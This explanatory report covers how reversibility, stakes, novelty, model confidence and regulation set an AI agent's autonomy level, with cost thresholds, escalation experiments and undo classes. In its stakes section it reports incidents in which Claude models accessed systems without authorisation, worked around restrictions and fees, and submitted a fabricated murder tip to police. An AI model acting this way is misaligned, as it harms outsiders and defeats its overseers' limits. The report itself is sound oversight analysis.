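# How reversibility, stakes, novelty, model confidence and regulation set an AI system's level of autonomy

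## What an autonomy level is and what it applies to

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands, editing records or sending messages. Suppose a subscription company uses one for customer support. In one afternoon, the agent reads a customer's file, edits a draft reply that an employee will send later, and deletes a customer's account. The model and tools are the same for all three actions, but almost all managers would let the agent read the file without their approval and would want to review the deletion before it happens. The edit falls somewhere in between, because a mistake would take the employee only a minute to fix, as long as they read the draft before sending it.

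An AI system's autonomy level is how much it may do without a person deciding, approving or watching. The people who deploy the system choose the level. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, describes a simple four-step scale in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). On the lowest step, an agent may recommend deleting an account, and an employee decides whether to do it. On the second, the agent prepares the deletion but carries it out only after a person explicitly approves that one action. On the third, the agent deletes the account unless someone who is watching steps in. On the top step, it deletes the account with nobody involved. Engineers call the upper three steps "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", respectively.

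Financial firms already run AI systems at several of these levels. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. The paper puts real-time card-fraud systems in its highest tier because they approve or decline payments within milliseconds, too fast for a person to check first.

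### From ten steps to five roles

Scales of this kind are much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while studying how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It runs from the person doing everything at step one to the machine doing the whole task without help or direction at step ten. In the condensed version that later writers usually reprint, the distinction between steps five and six still matters. The computer carries out its suggestion at step five if the person approves, and at step six unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

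A machine can collect all the information for a task and still leave every decision to a person, which a single scale of autonomy can't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and lets designers set a level for each. The support agent could have a high level for gathering and analysing information and a low one for carrying out deletions. The paper's criteria for choosing a level include the reliability of the automation and the severity of a wrong action's consequences, which are still two of the main considerations.

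Most scales for AI agents still use ordered levels but disagree about what the levels should measure. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that some scales measure how much of the work the system does by itself, some describe the system's role towards the user, and some describe the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), has the best-developed scale of user roles. They keep the model, tools and computer the same and give the agent the same request at every level, which is to help the user find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

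| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand, while the user plans and does the research | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | The user can edit the agent's work or take over any task |
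| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Shows its plan without inviting comment, chooses datasets, and stops for a password or a sign-off | The user can say beforehand which actions require approval |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around every obstacle | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

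The distinction between consultant and approver is subtler than the others. A level 3 agent may ask the user what the final report should look like before writing it, whereas a level 4 agent has already chosen a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks the user only to approve or reject that choice.

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since small errors compound over many steps when nobody intervenes. They accept it in closed environments, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and in work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

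Level numbers are not comparable across scales. An agent that stops for approval before a consequential action is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but level 2 in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security work. In that framework, level 4 means that the machine acts and people learn of it afterwards or not at all. So a buyer can't interpret a vendor's claim that its agent "runs at level 4" unless the vendor names the scale.

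### Autonomy, capability and agency

An AI system's autonomy level is what its deployers permit it to do, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. Better models invite more autonomy, but a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little, as Feng and colleagues point out, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple and well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the term "Allowed Autonomy Level" for what an organisation authorises an agent to do, and caps that level at the amount of accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

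Capability still limits which autonomy levels are sensible. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, observe that a task that requires human sign-off under a weaker model may safely be done without it under a stronger one, because the error rate is low enough. Autonomy and capability are also hard to separate in the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help and classes it as level 5 if it passes. If it fails, the evaluator adds help one level at a time until it succeeds. The test finds the least human involvement the agent needs to do the work, so it seems to measure capability. The result is an upper limit, and a deployer can still choose any lower level.

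Agency, which is what an agent's tools and data let it perceive and affect, is also separate from autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day. It has high autonomy and very little agency. Safin and Balta grade agency in five steps. An agent on the first step can only reason over text that someone supplies. The second step adds safe local tools, and the third adds reading from outside sources. The fourth adds writing things that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and the fifth adds writing things that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The support agent moves through the top three steps in one afternoon as it reads a file, edits a draft and then deletes an account.

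Crossing the two scales gives a plane, on which Safin and Balta mark four example configurations:

- The *Baseline* has little autonomy and little agency. A person supplies the text of a document, gets a summary back and carries it to the next system by hand. This hardly repays the trouble of having an agent.
- The *Supertool* has high agency and low autonomy. It can update a database record or send out a formal notification, but a human operator triggers each step.
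- The *Autonomous Monitor* has high autonomy and can only read. It scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, and it cannot alter any official record.
- The *Transformative Agent* has a great deal of both. It runs a whole procurement or contract filing and writes to authoritative records at every step, while a person watches and may intervene.

Safin and Balta consider the Supertool and the Monitor workable even under strict compliance rules, and the Transformative Agent the hardest to put into practice. They argue that the two dimensions constrain each other. If nobody checks the agent's steps, its mistakes go uncorrected, so its reach has to stay within what the model handles reliably by itself. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a qualitative sketch and two worked examples from the public sector, and the limit has not been measured. Card-fraud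 systems fit the argument awkwardly because they commit or refuse real payments without human approval, which puts them near the Transformative Agent's corner, yet banks use them. This is presumably tolerable because the systems perform only one task, within pre-set rules.

The OECD uses "agency" in a different sense, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. It means the capacity to form goals independently and reason about them over the long term, so a thermostat has autonomy but no agency. An agent that can access every database in a company but has no goals of its own would score high on Safin and Balta's scale but have little agency by the OECD's definition.

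### One product, many levels

An agent's actions differ so much in what they affect that a single autonomy level for the whole product will be wrong for some of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* illustrates this with software that tests other software for weaknesses. The framework lets such a tester generate and run attacks against an isolated copy of a system, within limits that a person has set beforehand, but requires a person to approve each attack against a live system. Under this framework, the tester has no single level of autonomy, because the level depends on the target even when the technique is the same.

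Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent in a test environment with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems, so they describe deployments instead of products. A deployment includes the model and its version, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner, all at a particular time. A material change to any of these can void earlier assurances. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise has the deployer choose autonomy for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. The support agent could reasonably delete dummy accounts without approval in a test copy of the customer database but need approval for every deletion in the real one.

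Autonomy levels for whole systems are still useful as ceilings. The bank BNY says 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform. Nobody can review each agent closely at that scale, and Hsu and colleagues want such platforms to cap, in software, the autonomy that any agent on them can have. A ceiling is also useful because actions that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. Levels set action by action will miss this risk unless somebody also checks the combination.

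Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for the most general ceiling on autonomy. In their analysis, risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent, and safety risks worry them most. This seems a fair reason to keep some control over any system with wide reach, but it is much less helpful for deciding whether an agent should need a person's approval to open a file.

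*From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from workplace AI, notes that the person using a system is not always the one who chose its autonomy level, who benefits from it or who is accountable for the consequences. On the support desk, a manager may set the level, an employee has to work with it, and the customer loses the account if the level is too high.

### Devices that change the level

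Deployers can add or remove human involvement in several ways while the agent runs. A *checkpoint* is a pause for human review at a fixed step. It occurs every time, regardless of the system's confidence or the quality of its output, so an auditor knows exactly where review took place. In an *escalation*, the system itself stops and hands a case to a person, for example because the inputs contradict each other or its confidence is low.

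Safin and Balta describe a public body that replaced a checkpoint with a confidence threshold. Its agent classifies incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. In the original design, a human expert confirmed every dispatch. As the classifier improved, misdirected documents became rare enough that the designers dropped this step from the working system and added the threshold. The agent now sends documents above the threshold automatically, which is level 5 on the scale of user roles, and refers those below it to an expert, which is level 4. The same action in the same product can therefore run at either level, depending on the case. Safin and Balta give no error rates, so their example illustrates the use of a threshold but doesn't show how well it works.

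After the change, escalation works only if the system detects that it needs help. If the classifier misreads a document with full confidence, an expert who is paying attention will catch the error at a checkpoint, but a confidence threshold won't flag it. Even when the system does stop, the person has to take over an unfamiliar case partway through, and Hsu and colleagues consider this handoff the main risk of the arrangement.

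Some decisions leave no time for either device. A computer that is leaking data to an intruder has to come off the network before anyone can read a request for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* handles such cases with an *action envelope*, a class of actions, with limits, that a person authorises in advance. The system may take these actions at once without further approval, and people audit a sample later. An action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the system may not take it at all. Every action inside the envelope must also be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. On the support desk, an envelope might let the agent suspend a suspicious account for up to 24 hours, with automatic restoration, while deletion would still need approval.

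How well an envelope limits a system depends on how it is enforced. A model may not follow a written instruction, but a tool that checks each call itself, as Safin and Balta recommend, rejects forbidden calls whatever the model attempts.

A *veto* stops one action that would otherwise go ahead, and a *halt* stops the agent altogether. Neither can undo a completed action, such as deleting an account. A veto requires a watcher with enough time to react, so it can't stop an action that finishes in milliseconds. A halt is the only control left to the user at level 5 of the scale of user roles. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that the halt must operate from outside the system it stops, because an attacker who has compromised the system has also compromised every check that runs on it.

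### Five factors

Five factors affect which autonomy level an action should have. *Stakes* are how much harm a wrong action would do, how widely the harm would spread and who would bear it. *Reversibility* is whether anyone can restore the state before the action, who can do it, how much money, time or effort it would take and by when they must do it. *Novelty* is how much the situation differs from those in which people have trained the system, tested it or seen it work. *Model confidence* is the system's estimate of the probability that its action is right. *Legal and regulatory requirements* are the binding rules that apply to the action, such as a rule that a human must make a certain decision.

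This list of five factors is a working convention, and published frameworks choose somewhat different ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure, then assigns levels by rule. Consequence is close to stakes. Time-criticality compares the time available with the time a competent person would need for review. It has no counterpart among the five factors and is treated here as part of the burden of asking a person. Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the model. It is more reliable than model confidence because a failed test can reveal an error even when the model's confidence is high. Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can influence the system's inputs. It overlaps only partly with novelty, because a skilled attacker will try to make a dangerous input look familiar.

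The five factors also differ in kind. Stakes and reversibility describe the action, so a deleted account is equally hard to restore whether a good or a poor agent deleted it. Novelty and model confidence describe what the system knows about the case, and a better model or a longer record can change them even when the action stays the same. Legal requirements describe neither the action nor the system's knowledge. If a statute reserves a decision for a human, the agent cannot lawfully make it alone, however confident it is and however easily the decision could be undone.

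## Stakes: how much harm an error would do

The stakes of an action depend on how badly an error would hurt each person, how many people it would hurt, who those people are and whether they agreed to the risk. If the support agent overcharges one customer by $5, the stakes are tiny. If it makes the same mistake in a renewal run for 40,000 customers, the company must refund $200,000, even though each customer lost only $5.

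Who bears the harm and whether they agreed to the risk are easy to overlook, because neither changes the total harm. Suppose an agent puts a wrong figure in a sales report, which costs the company $500, and makes a wrong charge, which costs a customer $500. The company chose to use the agent and saves money by using it, so it has little reason to complain about its loss. The customer never agreed to the agent's use and may not know about it. The company also has less reason to prevent the wrong charge, because someone else pays for it.

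Stakes are separate from the probability of error. Wrongly deleting an account does the same damage whether the agent makes that mistake once in ten deletions or once in ten thousand. People often use "risk" for both, so a "low-risk" action might be one that rarely goes wrong or one that does little harm when it does.

Stakes are also separate from reversibility. An agent that mistakenly shuts down a hospital's record system does serious harm while the system is off, even if an engineer can restart it with every record intact. An agent that misspells a customer's name in an email can't undo the mistake, but it does little harm. Being able to undo an action usually lowers the stakes because it cuts the harm short, but the harm done before then can still be serious.

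### When acting is cheaper than asking

High stakes are a reason to ask a person first, but asking has a cost too, in the person's time and in delay. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point at which the two costs balance. Let A be the cost of asking, W the average cost of a wrong action, and p the probability that the agent's action is right. If the agent asks, the cost is A. If it acts, there is no cost when it is right, and a cost of W when it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. So acting costs (1 − p) × W on average, and it is cheaper than asking when

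(1 − p) × W < A.

Dividing both sides by W gives 1 − p < A/W, which is the same as

p > 1 − A/W.

The right-hand side is the action threshold, τ. The ratio A/W is the error rate the deployer should tolerate before requiring review. If a wrong action does less harm than asking a question, the threshold falls below zero and asking is never worthwhile.

The table gives the threshold for three levels of stakes. The dollar figures assume that each question costs the company $2 of an employee's time. The last column gives the number of successes in a row, on similar and independent cases, that a team would need to see to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate was low enough.

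| Cost of a wrong action | With A = $2 | Threshold τ | Tolerable errors | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × A | $8 | 75% | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 100 × A | $200 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1,000 × A | $2,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

Raising the required reliability from 99% to 99.9% cuts the tolerable errors to a tenth, and showing that a system meets the higher standard takes ten times as much evidence. For rare, serious actions, a deployer may never collect the 3,000 comparable cases needed.

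W is an average over everything that might follow from the error, so unlikely but severe outcomes can make up most of it. Leaving other people's losses out of W is probably the easiest way to give an agent too much autonomy even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose every wrongly deleted account costs the company $50 in staff time, and one in ten of these deletions also destroys records worth $5,000 to the customer. Then W is $50 + $500 = $550, and the threshold is about 99.6%. A company that counted only its own $50 would set the threshold at 96% and accept one wrong deletion in 25, when the full costs justify only one in 275.

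The derivation makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that actions given 99% confidence succeed 99% of the time. It also assumes that the reviewer is always right, but real reviewers miss errors, which makes asking less valuable. It measures every cost on one scale, so an employee's three minutes and a customer's lost records need a common unit. Finally, it treats both costs as known and fixed, though DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that these costs may be uncertain or vary with the context.

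Poor calibration matters far more when stakes are high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the model's confidence raises the average loss, and that a larger bias raises it further. A model whose estimates run 5 percentage points too high will act on cases where its true chance of success is up to 5 points below the threshold for acting without asking. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a question, acting on the worst of these cases is, on average, 1.2 times as bad as asking. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad, the ratio rises to 6, and at 1,000 times it rises to 51. So a bias that a deployer could safely ignore for edits to a draft would be a serious problem for large payments.

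### How language models make the trade-off

A deployer could enforce the threshold in software, but many agents are left to choose for themselves when to stop and ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well language models make this choice. They used four large collections of recorded human decisions, each of which gave the model a question with two possible answers:

- whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking (119,390 bookings)
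- whether a lender approved a loan (20,000 applications, half of them successful)
- whether paid labellers judged a Wikipedia comment to be toxic (159,686 comments)
- which of two films a viewer rated more highly (pairs drawn from a million ratings)

In each trial, the model read a case along with a statistical hint, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It predicted the human decision and gave a one-sentence reason. Then, in a second message, it saw its prediction and had to either implement it or escalate to a person. Because the hint indicated roughly how accurate a prediction would be, the researchers could compare cases with different accuracies and see where the model stopped escalating. They ran 250 cases for each condition and fitted a straight line to the results. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line gives a 50%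 escalation rate.

All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, as they should, but their thresholds differed widely. In the standard condition, the models had no information about the cost of an error or a question. Each threshold therefore corresponds to a cost ratio implicit in the model's behaviour, which can be calculated from the formula for τ.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio W/A that would justify it |
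|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. This would be unjustified however harmful an error would be compared with an unnecessary escalation, because there would be no chance of error.

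Model size does not predict the threshold. The larger OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, has a threshold 38 points lower than GPT-5-nano's, whereas the larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's. A company that replaces a model with a cheaper one from the same family could therefore greatly change how often its agent acts alone, without changing the autonomy settings.

The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the hint, recorded how often the model escalated, and found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. This method assumes that a model's own uncertainty affects escalation in the same way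 as an equally strong hint, which may not be true.

Averages hide much of the error in models' self-estimates. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average and was actually right 78% of the time, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on toxic comments. Overconfidence also didn't make a model quick to act. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate of all the models and still escalated most of its cases. A deployer therefore has to measure a model's confidence separately from its threshold for acting.

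DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to make the thresholds reflect how bad an error is compared with escalating. They treated an error as four times as bad, which makes 75% the correct threshold, and counted how often each model chose the better option. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 62% of cases to begin with. Telling it the ratio raised this to 64%, and letting it reason at length left it at 62%, because it made better predictions but also escalated less. Doing both raised the figure to 79%. GPT-5-mini started at 65% and reached 76% with the ratio alone, 73% with more reasoning alone, and 87% with both, which still left it choosing the worse option about one time in eight. Telling an agent how bad errors are therefore helps, but it works best when the agent also has room to reason.

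Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on responses that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which the researchers had kept out of the training.

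This result is less impressive because the hint supplied the hardest input, the model's accuracy. Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that in the calculation. Its score dropped to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. The training had taught the model arithmetic that a few lines of ordinary code could do, but not how likely it was to be right.

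The experiment has other limits. Every task had only two possible answers, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what some person had done, so a model that disagreed with a careless lender was marked as mistaken. The models are also mostly small, and none is among the strongest now in use, so the exact thresholds won't much help someone choosing a model today. The method is more useful, because a deployer can run the same test on its own agent with its own cases. The spread between these eight models is a good reason to do so.

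### Small errors in large numbers

A deployer who sets an autonomy level for a type of action authorises every action of that type, often for months. Suppose the support agent suspends suspicious accounts without approval, and 0.1% of its suspensions are mistakes. Over 100,000 suspensions, it would wrongly lock out 100 customers, even though the error rate seems acceptable for a minor action that staff can reverse.

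Scale alone doesn't change the threshold. Reviewing all 100,000 suspensions would cost 100,000 × A, and the mistakes would cost 100 × W, so review is worthwhile if W is more than 1,000 times A, just as for a single suspension. The calculation no longer holds if the mistakes share a cause. Independent errors would be spread over the whole period, and their total would nearly always fall between about 70 and 130. But an update might make the agent treat hyphenated surnames as a sign of a fake account. Then there could be no mistakes for eleven months and 100 in one afternoon, all affecting the same kind of customer. The average is unchanged, but the 100 errors together would probably do more than 100 times the harm of one, because the support desk couldn't cope with the complaints and the company may have discriminated against a group of people.

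A deployer therefore needs to estimate the harm from the worst plausible batch of errors as well as from a typical error. Limiting the number of actions helps to contain a batch. For example, an action envelope that allows at most 20 suspensions an hour would stop the surname fault early, even if each suspension looked reasonable by itself.

Serious errors by AI agents have shared causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which puts the overall rate at about one in 120 million. All four cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration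 had connected the test environment to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the four in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, chosen because Claude might have had internet access in them. The rate in that group was about one in 47,000, more than 2,000 times the overall rate. An overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to stakes if errors cluster in one kind of situation and the deployer doesn't know how often that situation will come up.

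A model's habits can also be a shared cause of errors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers a different set of cases, in which Claude, among other things, used a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around a fee to access data. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Every copy of a model has the same habits, so a deployer who runs a thousand copies shouldn't expect their mistakes to be independent.

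### The Philadelphia police tip

One case in Anthropic's October report began with an action that looked harmless. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Late on the evening of 18 July, the model filled in the tip form and submitted it. According to Hutchinson's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. The model had invented the sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page didn't include a description of the perpetrator, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

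Anthropic had considered which actions might do harm, and its instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. They did not bar it from submitting forms. This is understandable, because most forms on random web pages are things like search boxes and newsletter sign-ups, where a mistake does almost no harm.

A false murder tip is much more serious. Detectives might spend days on it or question an innocent person who was on that street at the time, and the victim's family might get false hope. All of this harm would fall on people outside Anthropic who had not agreed to take part in a test. The police did not know about it until 7 October, 81 days after the tip arrived and nine days after Anthropic discovered it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

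The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic says that the cases in its report "had minimal real-world impact", which seems true of this one. But stakes depend on how much harm an error could do, so a good outcome is weak evidence that they were low. Hutchinson notes that the police have not explained why the tip went to spam, and Anthropic could not have counted on it. If a similar tip with a plausible name and phone number had arrived on another day, a detective might well have read it.

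A higher confidence threshold would probably not have prevented the tip. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The message was fine as example content, so the model could have been highly confident and, by the standard of its task, correct. The mistake was in W, the cost of a wrong form submission. Setting that cost close to zero puts the threshold close to zero or below it, which lets the agent submit any form.

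The type of action is therefore a poor basis for judging stakes. Typing into a search box and typing into a police tip form are technically the same action, but somebody may rely on the tip. A better rule for this test would have let the model use forms that only return information and made it stop before any form that sends a statement to a person or authority.

Random selection made the problem worse. Suppose one page in 10,000 has a form on which a false statement could do serious harm. The risk on any single page is small, but in a run over 50,000 pages the model would encounter about five such forms. Someone who approves a test like this has accepted those encounters, whether or not they thought of police sites when they wrote the instructions.

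### Harms that should not have a price

Some people will object to putting any price on a false murder tip, because of what a price can justify. Suppose a company values the harm of falsely accusing a customer of fraud at $10,000, and asking an employee costs $2. The agent could then accuse customers without review whenever it was at least 99.98% confident. Over 100,000 accusations, the company could let it accuse up to 20 innocent people, because checking every case would cost $200,000 and the company values the harm to those people at no more than that.

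A price higher than $10,000 would reduce the number of innocent people accused, but it would not answer the objection, which is to the reasoning itself. The company saves its employees' time, while the 20 customers suffer the accusations and get none of the savings. Adding the two together treats the company's gain as making up for a loss to customers who never agreed to the exchange.

Defenders of the calculation are right that refusing to put a monetary value on a harm doesn't remove the trade-off. A company that reviews each accusation for two minutes, when ten minutes would catch more errors, has accepted some false accusations to save money. It has implicitly set a monetary value on avoiding them, and a value that nobody has written down is harder to criticise. This is a good argument for doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that the calculation should settle every case.

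A deployer can both set a fixed limit, such as never letting the agent accuse a customer of fraud without a person's approval, and use the threshold for everything else. The limit is equivalent to setting W to infinity in the formula, which makes τ 100%, so no realistic level of confidence is enough. Employees will have to review many obvious cases, but this burden falls on the people who chose to use the agent.

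Fixed limits work better on classes of actions than on possible outcomes. A rule such as "never do anything that could contribute to a death" would stop an agent from rescheduling a medical appointment, whereas engineers can implement "never change a prescription without a pharmacist's approval." It is also easy to leave things off a list of forbidden actions. Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia test set fixed limits, but none of them covered the tip form. Where outsiders could get hurt, a list of permitted actions is safer because it forbids anything that nobody thought of.

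Leaving these decisions to the model's own caution would be a mistake. As a side check, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six of their models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people, and asked them to predict which group a person would save. The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, which the researchers consider appropriate for questions with no objectively correct answer. But Qwen3.5-9B, without a hint, matched the human choice in only 52% of cases, barely better than chance, and went ahead without asking anyone in 29% of cases.

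## Reversibility: what can be undone, by whom and until when

If the support agent deletes the wrong account, the customer may never notice if an employee restores it ten minutes later, but will lose everything in it if nobody can. The harm therefore depends partly on the backups and permissions around the agent. A better model can't reverse a settled payment, as Zhai, Li and Wang point out in *Revisable by Design* (2026).

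### Restoration, compensation and irreversibility

The strictest kind of undo puts everything back exactly as it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor can write that state back with the permissions it already has, without anyone else's help.
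- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent can undo its edit to a draft reply if the help-desk software keeps old versions, the agent can restore them and the draft hasn't been sent. An audit log may not be enough to undo a deletion, because it can record exactly what a deleted account contained without giving the agent any way to restore the account.

The conditions can also stop holding, so a claim that an action is reversible is incomplete unless it states a deadline. For example, a version history might keep old drafts for only 30 days, and the third condition fails as soon as a customer reads the new text.

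Compensation makes up for an action without restoring the earlier state. If the agent charges a customer twice, a refund returns the money, but the customer has still gone several days without it. Waghmare and Sufi call an action compensable if a known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost. In their definition, the party that took the action decides what is acceptable, which favors the company when the customer disagrees.

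An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the previous state or compensate for the action's effects. Destroying the only copy of a record and disclosing a secret are both irreversible.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi turn these distinctions into five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest a default autonomy policy for each. They also labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. The examples in the table apply their criteria to the support desk.

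| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Default policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Read a customer's file | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The actor restores the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Edit a draft after saving the old version | Act, then notify a person | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Book a courier that the company can cancel for $5 | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget | 18 |
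| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoke an employee's access | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Send a customer's records to a stranger | Never act alone | 115 |

Four ordinary cases show how much the class depends on details that a tool's name doesn't reveal.

A sent email is R4 in this scheme if the agent meant it for someone outside, even if the agent can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues, who use four similar classes, call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Either label can be right, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong opening hours, but not if it contained another customer's address. The R4 label is also awkward for a support agent, because a person would have to approve every reply to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't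 replace an assessment of severity, and the formula for the action threshold shows why. If a wrong reply costs $5 and asking costs $2, the agent needs only 60% confidence to send a reply, although nobody can unsend it.

A refund compensates for a wrong charge, so the charge is R2 as long as the refund covers the damage. If the charge emptied the customer's bank account and a rent payment failed, returning the money doesn't cover the late fee or repair the customer's relationship with the landlord. Refunding the wrong customer is R3 at best, because the company has to ask for the money back and may not get it.

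Deleting a database table is R1 if a backup contains every row, the agent has permission to restore it, and nobody outside noticed that the table was missing. If only an administrator can restore the backup, the deletion is R3. A backup may also be out of date, as when one made last night lacks today's orders. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi let a deployer lower an action's class because a saved copy exists only if the system confirms the copy before the action runs.

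In the last case, the agent edits a file by mistake and then restores it after a colleague has also worked on it. Restoring the file can destroy the colleague's work, even though the agent has a complete copy and permission to write it back.

### When undo destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's mistaken edit to a text file after a colleague had added a paragraph. They used four versions of the file that differed only in character set and line endings. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's paragraph every time. The second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. The third method, a merge that compared the versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's paragraph in all four files. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

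In one database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by dropping the table. This also deleted the other person's row. Because the database now matched its original state, an automated check comparing the two would have reported a successful recovery.

In one test of Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, the agent saved a change to the project's history and then a colleague saved another. An undo command that steps back by one removed the colleague's change from the history and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on disk. In another test, the documented undo restored all the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The researchers had labelled this tool R1, and the result shows that the label needs a condition.

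Even closing a browser tab can be reversible or irreversible, depending on the browser and the type of text field. When the researchers closed and reopened a tab containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi ran these small tests on made-up local data and picked them to probe particular claims, so the tests can't show how often undo fails in practice. The later edits also came one at a time, and simultaneous edits would probably be harder to handle. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an undo command always works.

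### How reliable the labels are

A deployer who sets autonomy by reversibility class needs accurate class labels. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their 536 labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and declined to rate two for lack of evidence. Of Sufi's 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher (less reversible) and 6 were lower.

The 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows the right answers. It also doesn't measure agreement between independent raters, because Sufi is one of the two authors and 139 of the ratings were AI suggestions that he approved in batches. The disagreements are still informative, since many came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

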